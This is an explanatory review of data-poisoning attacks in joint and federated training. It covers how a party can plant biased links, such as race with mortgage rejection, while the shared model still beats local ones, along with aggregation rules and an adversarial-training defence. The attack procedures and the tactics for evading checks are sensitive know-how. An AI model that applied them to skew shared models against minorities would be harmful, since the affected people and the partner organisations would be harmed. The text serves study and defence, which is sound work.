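# Data poisoning in joint training by a participant whose data still helps the others

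## Joint training and the rule that a shared model must beat a local one

Data poisoning means harming a machine-learning model by altering the records it learns from. When several organisations train one model together, any of them can poison it, because each depends on records that it did not collect and usually cannot inspect. Each contributing organisation is a party to the training. A party that sets out to do damage, alone or with others, is an attacker, and the remaining parties are its victims.

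Some attackers send worthless data, and the victims soon notice that the shared model is useless. A subtler attacker sends mostly good data, so the shared model is still better than any model a victim could have trained alone. A victim who sees this improvement has little reason to suspect that it should have been larger.

### Why competitors train together

Participants usually train jointly because they have too few of the right examples themselves. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that has treated too few lung cancer patients to train an accurate detector from its own scans. Other hospitals have more scans but can't share them because of patient privacy.

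Banks have a similar problem with fraud, since each bank sees only some of the schemes in circulation. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, simulated five banks, each with 200,000 synthetic payments and its own mix of fraud types. They scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a model catches most frauds and raises few false alarms. Models that the banks trained alone averaged 0.643. A model they trained jointly, without moving any data, reached 0.903, and a model trained on all the records in one place reached 0.925. Most of the gain came from fraud types missing from a bank's own records, on which banks scored above 0.94 after joint training. Roth and colleagues assumed that every bank was honest.

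Direct competitors already train models jointly in drug discovery. Nine pharmaceutical companies belong to a network run by the software company Apheris, and five of them (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) have jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules bound to them. According to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*, they used 20,167 private structures. On 1,056 structures held back from training, the share of drug-like molecules the model placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The joint model also beat every model fine-tuned on a single partner's data, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. These are Apheris' own figures, but a company needs the comparison with single-partner models to decide whether joining was worthwhile. Four companies, including AstraZeneca, have since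 begun a second project, on how tightly molecules bind to their targets.

Banks are at an earlier stage. Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran experiments with 13 financial institutions and reported that a jointly trained model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data (Swift, 2025). The experiments used ten million artificial transactions, and Swift planned a second phase with real ones. The Cancer AI Alliance is testing eight projects on patient data from four American cancer centres (Fred Hutch, 2026).

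### Two ways of combining data

In one arrangement, the parties send all their records to a single server that they have reason to trust. *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Hayes and Ohrimenko, 2019) describes such a server for groups of up to about twenty parties. The parties agree on the training code, and one of them sends it to the server. Each party can read the code and verify, through a hardware check called remote attestation, that the server is running exactly that code. The party uploads its records only after this check, encrypted and divided into training data and validation data. The server trains the model on the training data, then tests the finished model on the validation data, which was not used in training. The share of validation records that the model classifies correctly is its validation accuracy.

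The server decrypts the records only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that even the server's operator cannot read. There it trains a joint model on all the parties' training data and a local model for each party on that party's data alone. For each party, it then tests both models on that party's own validation data and returns one of them.

These protections keep the records secret but do not check whether they are accurate. The hardware guarantees that the agreed code ran on whatever the parties sent. No party can identify another's false records, because no party can see them.

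In federated learning, the other arrangement, the records never leave their owners. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Pravija Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical round. A server sends every party the current joint model. Each party trains the model for a few passes over its own data, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The party sends the changed parameters back as its update. The server combines the updates into a new joint model using a formula called the aggregation rule, and the next round starts from that model. Some versions have no central server, and each party averages its parameters with those of its neighbours.

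The drug companies worked in this second way. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, they combined their updates after every ten training steps, and each round had to wait for all five to report, so the slowest company set the pace. The companies agreed in advance on a format and on quality thresholds for their data. Each then checked its own records locally, since central inspection was impossible. Such checks catch honest mistakes but would offer little protection against a company that wanted to cheat, because the company that prepares the data also checks it.

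### The release rule

Hayes and Ohrimenko, whose attack introduced this constraint, attach a condition to the joint model. Write *f\** for the joint model, *fᵢ* for the local model of party *i*, and Errᵢ for a model's error rate on that party's validation data, which is one minus its validation accuracy. Party *i* receives the joint model only if

Errᵢ(*f\**) < Errᵢ(*fᵢ*).

The server returns the joint model to a party only if it beats that party's local model. If the joint model ties or does worse, the server returns the local model. The server decides separately for each party, so a small bank with a weak local model may receive the joint model while a large bank with a strong one does not.

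In federated learning, every party holds the joint model after each round, so nobody needs to release it, and the condition becomes a decision about whether to use it. The drug companies had such a decision in mind. By contract, every participant receives the result, but Apheris notes that they wanted a version they could compare with their in-house models.

The rule works well against junk data, such as random records that a party uploads to ruin the joint model or to learn something about the others from it. If the joint model performs worse than the local ones, the victims get their local models back and have lost only time. The attacker cannot prevent this by falsifying its own validation data, because the server judges each victim's models on that victim's records. Hayes and Ohrimenko therefore regard the rule as an incentive to supply data that helps the others.

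But the rule compares the joint model with the local model, and what poisoning takes away is a different quantity. Say that a hospital's local model is right on 80% of its validation records, and that an honest joint model would be right on 90%. An attacker brings the joint model down to 84%. The hospital compares 84 with 80 and accepts. It is four points better off than it would be alone and six points worse off than it would be if everyone had been honest, and it has no way to observe the six points, because nobody ever trained the honest model. In general the rule lets through any loss of accuracy smaller than the gain from pooling. In the simulation by Roth and colleagues that gain was 0.26 on the F1 scale. An attacker could have pushed the joint score from 0.903 down to 0.65 and the average bank would still have done slightly better with the joint model than without it. (A victim might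 prefer to measure its loss against a coalition baseline, the model that the victims would get by training together without the attacker, but the rule does not require anyone to train one.)

Validation accuracy is also an average over all of a party's records, so an attacker can do severe damage to a small group without lowering it much. Suppose that 3% of the hospital's patients belong to some minority, and that an honest joint model would be right about 90% of patients, both in that minority and overall. If the attacker makes the model wrong about every minority patient, overall accuracy falls by only 2.7 points, to 87.3%, and the joint model still easily beats the local one.

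### What an attacker may want

How much protection the rule gives depends on the attacker's aim. The crudest aim is to lower accuracy overall, which Pravija Raj and colleagues call an untargeted attack. The rule helps against this attack because it caps the damage to each victim at that victim's gain from joining. An attacker who exceeds the cap only sends the victim back to its local model.

An attacker may instead want the model to make errors on one group of people or cases. Hayes and Ohrimenko imagine banks that pool their records to train a model for mortgage decisions. One bank alters its records so that a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, is correlated with rejection. The joint model learns the correlation, and the other banks begin to reject applicants with that attribute. The attacker doesn't need to do anything more, because such applicants already apply to the other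 banks. Because those banks see these applicants, they may also detect the attack if they check accuracy for that group separately.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a mark of its choice, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, to some training records and gives those records a wrong label. The model learns to associate the mark with that label and behaves normally on everything else. The victims' validation data don't contain the mark, so their tests show almost no loss and are unlikely to reveal the attack. The attack does require an extra step after training, because someone must give the model an input that carries the mark.

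Finally, the attacker may care less about the errors themselves than about its position relative to its rivals. Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, describe three private healthcare companies that jointly train a detector for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, while competing for the same customers. Any improvement one company makes to the detector also improves its competitors' services. Nguyen and colleagues model how much synthetic data each company would choose to generate for joint training, and find that stronger competition reduces the amount. Contributing less data is not sabotage, but a saboteur could have the same motive. A rival might seek an advantage through general damage, a trigger or errors on one group. In the mortgage example, the applicants whom the other banks reject may take their business to the bank that planted the link. However, all parties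 ordinarily receive the same model, so an attacker who spoils it also spoils its own copy, unless it finds a way to keep a better one.

### Poisoned records, poisoned updates and the aggregation rule

On the pooled server, an attacker can only manipulate the records it uploads, by changing their labels, their contents, or both. The server then trains on those records. In federated learning, the attacker can still poison its records and train on them as the protocol prescribes, but it can also skip the training and put any numbers it likes in its update, which is called model poisoning. Model poisoning offers finer control because the update need not correspond to any possible set of records. Data poisoning is less direct and often harder to notice, since the attacker's update comes from the same training procedure as everyone else's.

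How much a false update changes the shared model depends on the aggregation rule. The standard rule is the mean, usually weighted by the number of records each party holds. The median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. These last two are examples of robust aggregation, which is meant to limit the effect of outlying or harmful updates.

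One parameter of the model is enough to show the difference. Suppose four honest parties of equal size send the values 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 for it, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of the five values. The result then depends on the value the fifth party sends.

| The fifth party sends | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (honest) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 9.0 (a crude attack) | 2.66 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
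| 0.8 (a modest attack) | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A single attacker who knows or can guess the other values can set the mean to any value it wants. For example, it can send −19.3 to make the mean exactly −3. The median and the trimmed mean prevent this and almost cancel the crude attack, but they do no better than the mean against the modest attack, and slightly worse in this example. The modest attack's value of 0.8 lowers all three results, but it can't be identified as false because an honest party also sent 0.8. An attacker who must keep the joint model good enough to pass the release rule has good reason to send such values.

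Robust rules can also disadvantage honest parties. Suppose the value of 1.4 comes from the only bank that has seen a certain type of fraud. The trimmed mean discards it in the first row of the table, where everyone is honest, and the median would be the same if the bank had sent 5 instead. In the simulation by Roth and colleagues, the gain from joining came mainly from differences in the banks' experience, so a rule that discounts unusual updates may lose part of that gain.

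## The 2018 contamination attack on pooled records

A pooled server trains directly on everyone's records, so an attacker has no aggregation rule to get past. The attacker controls only what it uploads, and its main obstacle is the release rule. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2018) presented an attack at NeurIPS that easily gets past this rule. In their experiments, one party out of ten could skew the joint model against a group of its choice, and the other nine would still have received the model because it beat their local ones.

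In a contamination attack, the attacker picks an attribute and a label, then alters some of its own records so that the two appear together. In the mortgage example, the malicious bank uploads records of people of the chosen race whom it supposedly turned down.

The attack works best in small groups like those that Hayes and Ohrimenko had in mind. One user among the thousands who contribute to an email service supplies too little data to shift a model much, whereas each of ten equal banks supplies a tenth of the data. The attacker doesn't need to know what is in the other parties' records. It doesn't need to see the joint model's parameters either, so the attack would work even if the model stayed encrypted on the server. An attacker may also control several parties. The server mixes all the records before training, so it makes no difference which of those parties uploads the altered records.

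A NeurIPS reviewer of Hayes and Ohrimenko's paper asked how the release rule affects the attacker itself, a question the published paper does not go into. The attacker's copy of the joint model also contains the planted link. But the attacking bank knows about the link and still has its original records, so it could ignore the joint model's predictions for the affected applicants and assess them with a model of its own. It has to do something like this to win the applicants the other banks reject, since otherwise it would reject them too.

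### How the attacker alters its records

The attacker first sets a budget, the number of records it will alter. It might base this on how many it can alter before someone is likely to notice. It starts with the records that already carry the chosen label and changes only their attribute. If it runs out of these, it changes both the attribute and the label in records with other labels.

Suppose a bank uploads 2,000 past mortgage applications, 600 of which it rejected, and can alter up to 1,000 of them. It sets the applicant's race to one it has chosen in all 600 rejected applications. It does the same in 400 approved applications and changes their decisions to rejections. The server now holds 1,000 records of rejected applicants of the chosen race, most of them false in at least one field.

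These changes probably differ in their effect. A rejected application with only the race changed still shows the true income, debts and outcome, so the model learns correctly from it how finances affect the decision. It also does little to make the model associate race with rejection, because the applicant's finances already explain the outcome. Approved applications that the bank has relabelled combine good finances with a bad outcome, and they have the applicant's race in common. An attacker with a small budget and plenty of rejected applications would use up the budget on those and never relabel any approved ones. Hayes and Ohrimenko do not separate the two effects in their results.

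The same procedure applies to text, except that the attacker adds a word to a document instead of overwriting a field. The attacker can also set a combination of attributes at once, such as single and male.

A thousand false records in a pool of 20,000 can be enough to change what a model learns about a group, because their effect depends on how many genuine records the pool holds from that group. Suppose the false records all carry a certain attribute, as do 10% of the other 19,000. The group then has 1,900 genuine records and 1,000 false ones, so about a third of its records are false. If only 2% of the other records carry the attribute, there are 380 genuine ones, and 72% of the group's records are false. By this reckoning, attacks on small minorities need the fewest false records.

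### When the attack counts as a success

Two things have to happen. The victim must receive the joint model under the release rule. The joint model must also have learned the false link, and Hayes and Ohrimenko measure this by what they call contamination accuracy. Let *X* be a set of test records, *a* the chosen attribute, *l* the chosen label and *f\** the joint model. Then

contamination accuracy = |{*x* in *X* : *x* has *a* and *f\**(*x*) = *l*}| / |{*x* in *X* : *x* has *a*}|.

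Contamination accuracy is the share of records with the chosen attribute to which the model gives the chosen label. Suppose the chosen label is rejection, and 50 of a bank's 1,000 validation records describe applicants of the chosen race. If a joint model trained on honest data rejects 6 of these applicants, its contamination accuracy is 12%. If the model rejects 17 after the attack, the figure rises to 34%.

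The name "contamination accuracy" is confusing, because a high value is good for the attacker and bad for everyone else. The measure also ignores whether a rejection was right. Some of the 6 applicants presumably deserved rejection, and some of the extra 11 may have too. The level therefore means little by itself, and the rise after the attack is more informative. If the attack only pushes records towards the chosen label, the error rate in the group can have grown by at most that rise, which is 22 points here. Another NeurIPS reviewer of Hayes and Ohrimenko found the measure interesting but wanted a better motivation for it.

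### Three datasets and ten parties

Hayes and Ohrimenko tested the attack on three public datasets. Adult holds people's age, occupation, education and pay. It is normally used to predict pay, but here the model predicted education, in four levels from low to high, and the attacker linked being Black to low education. Credit Card holds customers' payment histories. The model predicted who would default, and the attacker linked default to single men. News20 is a collection of newsgroup posts on 20 topics. The attacker added the word "Computer" to posts and labelled them as baseball posts, and in a separate experiment did the same with "BMW".

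The researchers divided each dataset's training records equally among ten parties, at most one of which was an attacker, and trained fairly small neural networks on the records. They repeated each experiment 50 times with new random divisions and averaged the results. The table gives contamination accuracy for an honest pool and for a pool in which 5% of all training records are contaminated.

| Dataset | Chosen attribute | Chosen label | Records per party | Honest pool | 5% contaminated |
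|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Black | Low education | 2,000 | 0% | 22% |
| Credit Card | Single and male | Default | 2,000 | 11% | 23% |
| News20 | The word "Computer" | Baseball | 1,075 | 0% | 37% |
| News20 | The word "BMW" | Baseball | 1,075 | 0% | 38% |

The attack also met the other condition, since the joint model had a higher validation accuracy than the local model in every plot, though its lead shrank as the contamination grew. The plots for Adult and Credit Card go up to 10% contamination. Those for News20 stop at 5%, so they don't show whether the joint model would still have beaten the local model if an attacker had contaminated all of its posts.

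The result is clearest on News20. A mention of BMW doesn't suggest that a post is about baseball, and the honest model never predicted baseball for such posts, so nearly all of the 38% must be errors. On Credit Card, the honest model already predicted default for 11% of single men, and the attack roughly doubled that share.

The Adult figure is harder to interpret. Without an attack, the model put no Black people in the lowest education class. Unless the validation set contained no Black people with low education, that model was wrong about all of them, and some of the 22% may be correct predictions that the attack produced by accident. The result still matters because the attacked model bases a prediction on race, which should be irrelevant. In an extra experiment, the attacker linked being Black to high education instead, and the model learned that link about as well.

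None of these experiments produced a complete link at 5% contamination. The model still gave most records in the targeted group some other label. The incomplete link also helps the attacker, because a bank's staff would notice a model that rejects every applicant from one group more easily than a model that rejects somewhat more of them.

### Whose data the release rule tests

The attacker supplies 10% of the pool, so contaminating 5% of the pool takes half of the attacker's data, or 1,000 of its 2,000 records on Adult and Credit Card and about 540 of its 1,075 posts on News20. The Adult and Credit Card plots extend to 10%, and the joint model still beat the local one there, even though the attacker contributed no honest records.

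This happens because the other parties also contribute data. Even in that extreme case, a victim with 2,000 records of its own gets a model trained on 18,000 honest records and 2,000 contaminated ones. The release rule compares the whole pool with the victim's 2,000 records, and the attacker's share of the pool is too small to determine the outcome.

Hayes and Ohrimenko write that their attacker is "constrained to provide also 'useful' data", since otherwise the victims would keep their local models. With ten parties this constraint hardly binds. It would bind with two. If a hospital pools its scans with a single partner, any gain must come from that partner's scans, and a partner that contaminated all of them would probably fail the test. When there are more parties, the honest ones can carry the attacker. With one fully contaminated party, the pool is still 67% honest if there are three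 equal parties, 90% if there are ten and 95% if there are twenty. (A larger group also dilutes the attack, because one party in twenty can contaminate at most 5% of the pool. But on these datasets 5% was enough.)

The release rule counts a party's data as useful if the pool that contains it beats a model trained alone. A stricter definition would count the data as useful only if the pool does better with it than without it. Checking this requires training the coalition baseline, which the attack experiments do not include. The results therefore do not show whether an attacker who contaminated half of its records made the joint model better or worse overall.

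The attacker may well have made the model better, because it also supplied 1,000 genuine records, and any contaminated record that kept its original label was accurate apart from the chosen attribute. An attacker that improves the model would pass the stricter test too and could still plant its link, because both tests use accuracy averaged over all records. Hayes and Ohrimenko found several simple checks on the parties' data unreliable and proposed changing the training procedure instead.

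### How much harm the rule leaves room for

A short calculation gives the size of the gap in the rule. Let *G* be a victim's gain from honest pooling, that is, the validation accuracy of an honest joint model minus that of the victim's local model. Let *q* be the share of the victim's validation records that carry the chosen attribute. Suppose the attack turns right answers into wrong ones on a share *c* of those records and changes nothing else. The joint model then loses *q* × *c* of its accuracy, and it still beats the local model as long as

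*q* × *c* < *G*.

Suppose a victim's local model is right on 70% of its validation records and a joint model trained without the attack would be right on 75%, so *G* is 5 points. The group makes up 5% of the records, and the attack turns correct answers into wrong ones for 40% of the group. This lowers the joint model's accuracy by 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 points, to 73%. That is still better than 70%, so the server releases the model. In a validation set of 1,000 records, the attack causes 20 extra errors, all among the group's 50 records.

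With the same gain of 5 points, the room for harm depends on the size of the group.

| Share of records with the attribute (*q*) | Share of the group the attack can spoil (*c*) |
|---|---|
| 2% | No limit |
| 5% | Anything below 100% |
| 10% | Anything below 50% |
| 20% | Anything below 25% |
| 50% | Anything below 10% |

The rule protects only large groups, and only partly. Even the limit in the 5% row doesn't restrict the attack in practice, because an attack can only spoil answers that were right. If the honest joint model is right about 75% of the group, *c* cannot exceed 75% and the loss cannot exceed 3.75 points, so the server would release a model even if it was wrong about every member of the group.

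The published results are consistent with this. Contamination accuracy rose by 12 to 38 percentage points in the four experiments. If the targeted group made up 5% of the validation records and every additional record given the chosen label was a new error, overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.6 to 1.9 points.

A real attack also does some damage outside the group. If it causes errors on a share *d* of the other records, the condition becomes

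*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *d* < *G*.

In the example, errors on 1% of the other records would lower the joint model's accuracy by another 0.95 points, to about 72%, which is still enough. Because the group is small, though, errors outside it quickly use up the attacker's margin. If *d* were 4%, the total loss would be 5.8 points and the victim would get its local model back. The attacker therefore has a reason to keep its other records accurate, apart from the risk of inspection.

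Both *q* and *G* differ from one party to the next, so the rule does not protect every party equally. If two banks would each gain 5 points from honest pooling, and an attack spoils the answers for 40% of a minority, a bank with 5% of its records from that minority loses 2 points and receives the contaminated model. A bank with 20% loses 8 points and gets its local model back. The rule therefore protects the bank with many customers from the minority but gives the contaminated model to the bank with few, which also has fewer records for noticing the problem. A strong local model also protects a bank, because one that already scored 74% alone would not receive a joint model that scored 73%.

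Even a victim who knew what accuracy to expect could easily miss the loss. On a validation set of 1,000 records, a model whose true accuracy is 75% will often score a point or two higher or lower by chance (the standard error is about 1.4 points), so a score of 73% would not look alarming.

### Limits of the evidence

The datasets are small and old. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026), which still uses two of them, dates Adult to 1996 and the credit card records to 2009. Their size matters more than their age. A party with 2,000 records tends to have a weak local model, so it gains a lot from pooling, and a large gain leaves a lot of room for harm. A bank with millions of customers might gain much less, and the same attack might then fail the release rule. The bank's gain would depend on whether the other banks had seen things that it had not, as in the fraud simulation by Roth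 and colleagues.

All ten parties also had similar data, because Hayes and Ohrimenko divided the records at random. They acknowledge that real parties often differ. They did split Adult by occupation among nine parties, to test whether their defence reduces accuracy when the parties' data differ. The ordinary joint model reached an accuracy of 71.5%, but no party was an attacker, so the paper has no evidence on how well the attack works among dissimilar parties. Differences between parties can raise the gain from pooling, which lets the attacker do more harm while the others still benefit, but they can also leave one party with unusual customers for whom the joint model is no better than its own.

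The release rule is meant to use each party's own validation records, but the datasets were so small that the experiments used one validation set for all parties, with 10,000 records for Adult and Credit Card and 7,125 for News20. Every party therefore had the same share of records from the targeted group, and results on a set that large vary little by chance. The finding that the server would have given the joint model to all parties thus applies to an average party. With separate, smaller validation sets, some victims would probably have received the joint model and others their local one.

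These limits mostly concern how often the attack would pass the release rule. The results may well also understate how strong the planted link can become. A reviewer of Hayes and Ohrimenko's paper pointed out that the procedure for altering records does not seem to be the most general, and asked whether the attacker could find the best attributes and labels by optimisation. The published attacker takes its records in the order they come and makes the same change to each, with no optimisation.

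### What later work has added

Later studies have mostly changed the setting or the method instead of repeating the experiment. *UTrace* (2024) lists three common aims of poisoning: backdoors, errors on a few inputs selected in advance, and a general loss of accuracy. A contamination attack fits none of these well, since it targets a whole group that occurs naturally in the victims' data. Several papers from 2020 studied attacks on such groups, but without the release rule.

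*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes an attacker who designs records to widen the gap between two groups while keeping accuracy up, much as the reviewer had suggested. On COMPAS, a common dataset in fairness research, the attack made the model more unfair, with a smaller effect on accuracy. But when the attacker had no access to the model, accuracy fell drastically once the poisoned share passed about 20%, which would make the attack easier to detect. One of ten equal parties could contaminate only half that share.

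*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) compares attackers who choose labels for their records with attackers who only choose which records to supply. The second kind is hard to catch with an audit. A bank, for example, could leave out the successful applicants from one group, and every record it uploaded would still be true.

Poisoning can considerably reduce a model's accuracy on a small group. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports an attack that lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women in the Adult dataset who were high school graduates. If such a group made up 2% of a victim's validation records, the attack would lower overall accuracy by 0.3 points, and almost any gain from pooling would offset that.

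Other researchers kept the pooled records but replaced the trusted server with encrypted computation. *SafeNet* (2022) considers an attacker who poisons the datasets of some of the owners, which is close to the situation in the 2018 paper. *Truth Serum* (2022) describes an attacker who poisons the training data to learn more about other people's records from the finished model. Encryption does not prevent this, because it protects the computation but each party still chooses its own data. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proves that an attacker who corrupts some of the parties can raise the average error of any joint training protocol.

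Hayes and Ohrimenko left federated learning for future work, noting that an attacker there could adjust its attack as training goes on. Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025) carried out such an attack by model poisoning in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*. The malicious party trains its model both for accuracy and for the largest possible gap between two groups in how often they receive a favourable prediction. The researchers tested the attack with ten parties whose data were similar and a server that combined the updates by a weighted mean. On the Adult dataset, one attacker raised the gap from 0.371 to 0.443 and two raised it to 0.498. Accuracy was 70.8% without an attack, 72.4% with one attacker and 71.3% with two. On loan-default records, two attackers raised the gap from 0.108 to 0.201, and accuracy rose slightly.

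In these experiments the attackers met a stricter condition than the release rule. Their joint model did as well as an honest joint model, so a victim would have seen no loss even if it could have compared the two. However, this depended on the parties having similar data. When Kasyap and colleagues divided the records by an attribute instead of at random, one attacker reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 59.6%, and two reduced it to 50.3%. Any victim whose local model was more than 60% accurate would have refused the joint model.

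Trivedi and colleagues simulated three lenders, one of them malicious, and found a similar contrast between datasets. On the credit card records, a moderate attack reduced the accuracy of the attacker's own model by only about 0.6 points compared with an honest run. Among people who truly belonged to the class the model was meant to identify, the rate at which it identified them differed by 0.55 between men and women. That gap overstates the attack's effect, because models trained on the same records without an attacker already had gaps of around 0.4. On Adult, the attacker's model lost between 5.7 and 23.8 points of accuracy, depending on the strength of the attack, and anyone who compared it with an honest model would notice the loss.

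## Removing patterns specific to one party: a defence and its limits

The release rule uses only the joint model's accuracy averaged over all of a victim's records. Hayes and Ohrimenko tried three simple but more detailed checks, and found that each misses some attacks or suits only certain kinds of data. They then proposed a change to the training, meant to stop the joint model from learning patterns that come from one party alone.

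### Three simple checks

One check computes the joint model's precision for each label, meaning the share of records assigned that label that actually have it. Contamination should lower precision for the attacker's chosen label. On the Adult dataset, when contaminated records made up 10% of the pool, precision was clearly worse for low education than for the other three labels. But at that level all of the attacker's records are contaminated, and the signal weakened at lower levels. On News20, precision varied so much among the 20 topics that a low value meant little. Even when the check finds the chosen label, it doesn't identify the chosen attribute.

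Another check compares the parties' records, two parties at a time. For an attribute such as race, a chi-square test gives a p-value, the probability that two parties would differ by chance at least as much as they do if their records came from the same population. On Adult, the test could not tell an attacker who altered 1% of its records from an honest party, since both gave p-values of 0.30 to 0.40. Once the attacker had altered more than 5%, the p-value fell well below 0.05. (The paper's wording appears to be reversed here. It treats the high p-values as grounds to reject the null hypothesis of independence and the low ones as grounds to accept it. Normally a low p-value counts against the null hypothesis, which here is that the attribute's distribution does not depend on the party.)

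Those percentages refer to the attacker's own records, so the test starts to work when about 100 of the attacker's 2,000 records are altered, which is 0.5% of the pool. An attack that contaminates 5% of the pool alters ten times as many, and this test would probably have exposed it on Adult. But the test assumes that honest parties have similar records, which is false if one bank lends mostly to students and another mostly to farmers. Ten parties also make 45 pairs to compare, so a threshold of 0.05 would produce about two false alarms per attribute even if everyone were honest. The test doesn't suit text, where every word is an attribute and most words are rare. An attacker who expected the test could also evade it by swapping the attribute's values between records, which would leave its total unchanged.

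For the last check, the server trains a model on the data of every party but one and tests it on the records of the party left out. A model trained on honest records should do badly on false ones. Hayes and Ohrimenko found a negligible difference between attacker and victim when contaminated records made up 1–8% of "the training set". By the paper's definitions, that phrase means the whole pool, so 8% would be 80% of the attacker's records. A model trained on honest data seems unlikely to do equally well on such records, so the figure may refer to the attacker's own data. At 8%, 160 of the attacker's 2,000 records would then be false. If the model would have been right about 70% of these before the attacker changed them, the attacker's score drops by at most 5.6 points, which could pass for an ordinary difference between parties. The check also requires an extra model for each party.

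### A second model that guesses the party

Hayes and Ohrimenko recommend defending with adversarial training, in which two models learn with opposed aims. They adapted a method by Louppe and colleagues for making a model's predictions independent of a sensitive attribute, replacing that attribute with the party's identity.

The server knows which party uploaded each record. While it trains the joint model *f\**, it also trains a second model, *g*, to predict the party using only the joint model's output, which is the scores it gives to the possible labels. The server trains *f\** both to predict the labels and to keep *g* from identifying the party.

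In the mortgage example, a joint model that has learned the planted link gives high rejection scores to many of the malicious bank's records, because that bank uploaded so many rejected applicants of the chosen race. The second model then learns that a high rejection score points to that bank. To defeat the second model, the joint model has to lower those scores, which it can do by giving race less weight. The defence works without telling the server which bank is malicious, or which attribute and label it chose.

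Let *L*(*f\**) be the average logarithm of the probability that the joint model gives to the correct label, and *L*(*g*) the average logarithm of the probability that *g* gives to the correct party. Both are higher when the model does better. The server looks for the solution of

min over *f\**, max over *g*, of *c* × *L*(*g*) − *L*(*f\**).

The weight *c* determines how much the joint model should give up to keep the parties indistinguishable. Hayes and Ohrimenko set it to 3 because training then converged on all three datasets. This is a heavy weight. Suppose some feature of the predictions lets *g* raise the probability it gives the right party from 10% to 12% on every record. The logarithm rises by 0.18, which adds three times as much, or 0.55, to the joint model's loss. The feature would be worth keeping only if it reduced the joint model's own prediction loss by more than that, for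 example by raising the probability it gives the correct label from 50% to over 86%.

Hayes and Ohrimenko also tested a variant for attackers who control several parties. In the basic version, the joint model's aim is met whenever *g* gives a low probability to the correct party, even if *g* confuses one malicious party with another. The variant rules this out by pushing *g* towards giving every party the same probability.

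### The theorem

Hayes and Ohrimenko support the defence with a theorem about three quantities. *Q* is the party that a record came from, *F* is the joint model's output for the record, and *Z* describes any contamination in the record. The theorem uses entropy, written *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits. *H*(*F*) is the uncertainty about the output before one knows anything else, and *H*(*F*|*Q*) is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows the party. When two quantities are independent, knowing one does not change the uncertainty about the other.

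The theorem guarantees that the predictions are independent of the contamination if two conditions hold. The party must fully determine the contamination, so that *H*(*Z*|*Q*) = 0, and the predictions must be independent of the party.

The proof needs the lemma *H*(*F*|*Q*) ≤ *H*(*F*|*Z*), which means that knowing the party *Q* leaves no more uncertainty about the output *F* than knowing the contamination *Z* does. The party determines the contamination, so learning *Z* adds nothing once *Q* is known, and *H*(*F*|*Q*) = *H*(*F*|*Q*,*Z*). Extra information never increases uncertainty on average, so *H*(*F*|*Q*,*Z*) ≤ *H*(*F*|*Z*).

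The rest takes three steps.

1. The predictions are independent of the party, so *H*(*F*|*Q*) = *H*(*F*).
2. By the lemma, it follows that *H*(*F*) ≤ *H*(*F*|*Z*).
3. Knowing *Z* cannot increase the uncertainty about *F*, so *H*(*F*|*Z*) ≤ *H*(*F*). The two must therefore be equal, which means that *F* and *Z* are independent.

The theorem is correct and follows almost immediately from its conditions, since predictions that contain no information about the party can't contain any about something the party determines. Whether it offers protection in practice depends on how closely real parties and real training meet its two conditions.

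### What the experiments found

Hayes and Ohrimenko tested the defence on Adult and Credit Card with 10% of the pooled records contaminated, and on News20 with 5%. On all three datasets, the defended joint model had much lower contamination accuracy than the undefended one, and higher validation accuracy than both the undefended joint model and the local model. On Adult, its contamination accuracy stayed close to that of a victim's local model no matter how many records the attacker contaminated. The result was similar for the link to high education.

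On the same dataset, the researchers spread the contaminated records over one to nine of the ten parties, keeping the total at 5% or 10% of the pool. The defence still reduced contamination accuracy when seven parties were malicious, but at the 5% level each of the seven had only about 143 contaminated records, or 7% of its data. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker gains little by spreading a fixed number of contaminated records over more parties. It did not test the defence against seven parties that each contaminate half of what they upload.

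When the Adult dataset was divided among the nine parties by occupation, the defence lowered validation accuracy only from 71.5% to 70.9%. Hayes and Ohrimenko then trained a new model to identify which party a record came from, using the joint model's output. This model was right 64.2% of the time without the defence and 19.3% with it, compared with 11.1% by chance. The defence removed about 85% of the advantage over guessing. This also helps protect privacy. If the parties were hospitals, for example, it would be harder to tell which one a patient's record came from.

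The test needed a fresh model because the second model's failure during training proves little. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a model to recognise the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writers' race. By the end of training, the opposing model guessed race with 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the same data, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that neither had seen. Without any attempt to hide race, accuracy was 64.5%. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found the same problem in pooled gene data from mice, where a separate classifier could still recover much of the information that training was meant to remove. Hayes and Ohrimenko's 19.3% is a fair measurement by this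 standard, but it also shows that the theorem's second condition held only approximately.

### Attackers who mix false and genuine records

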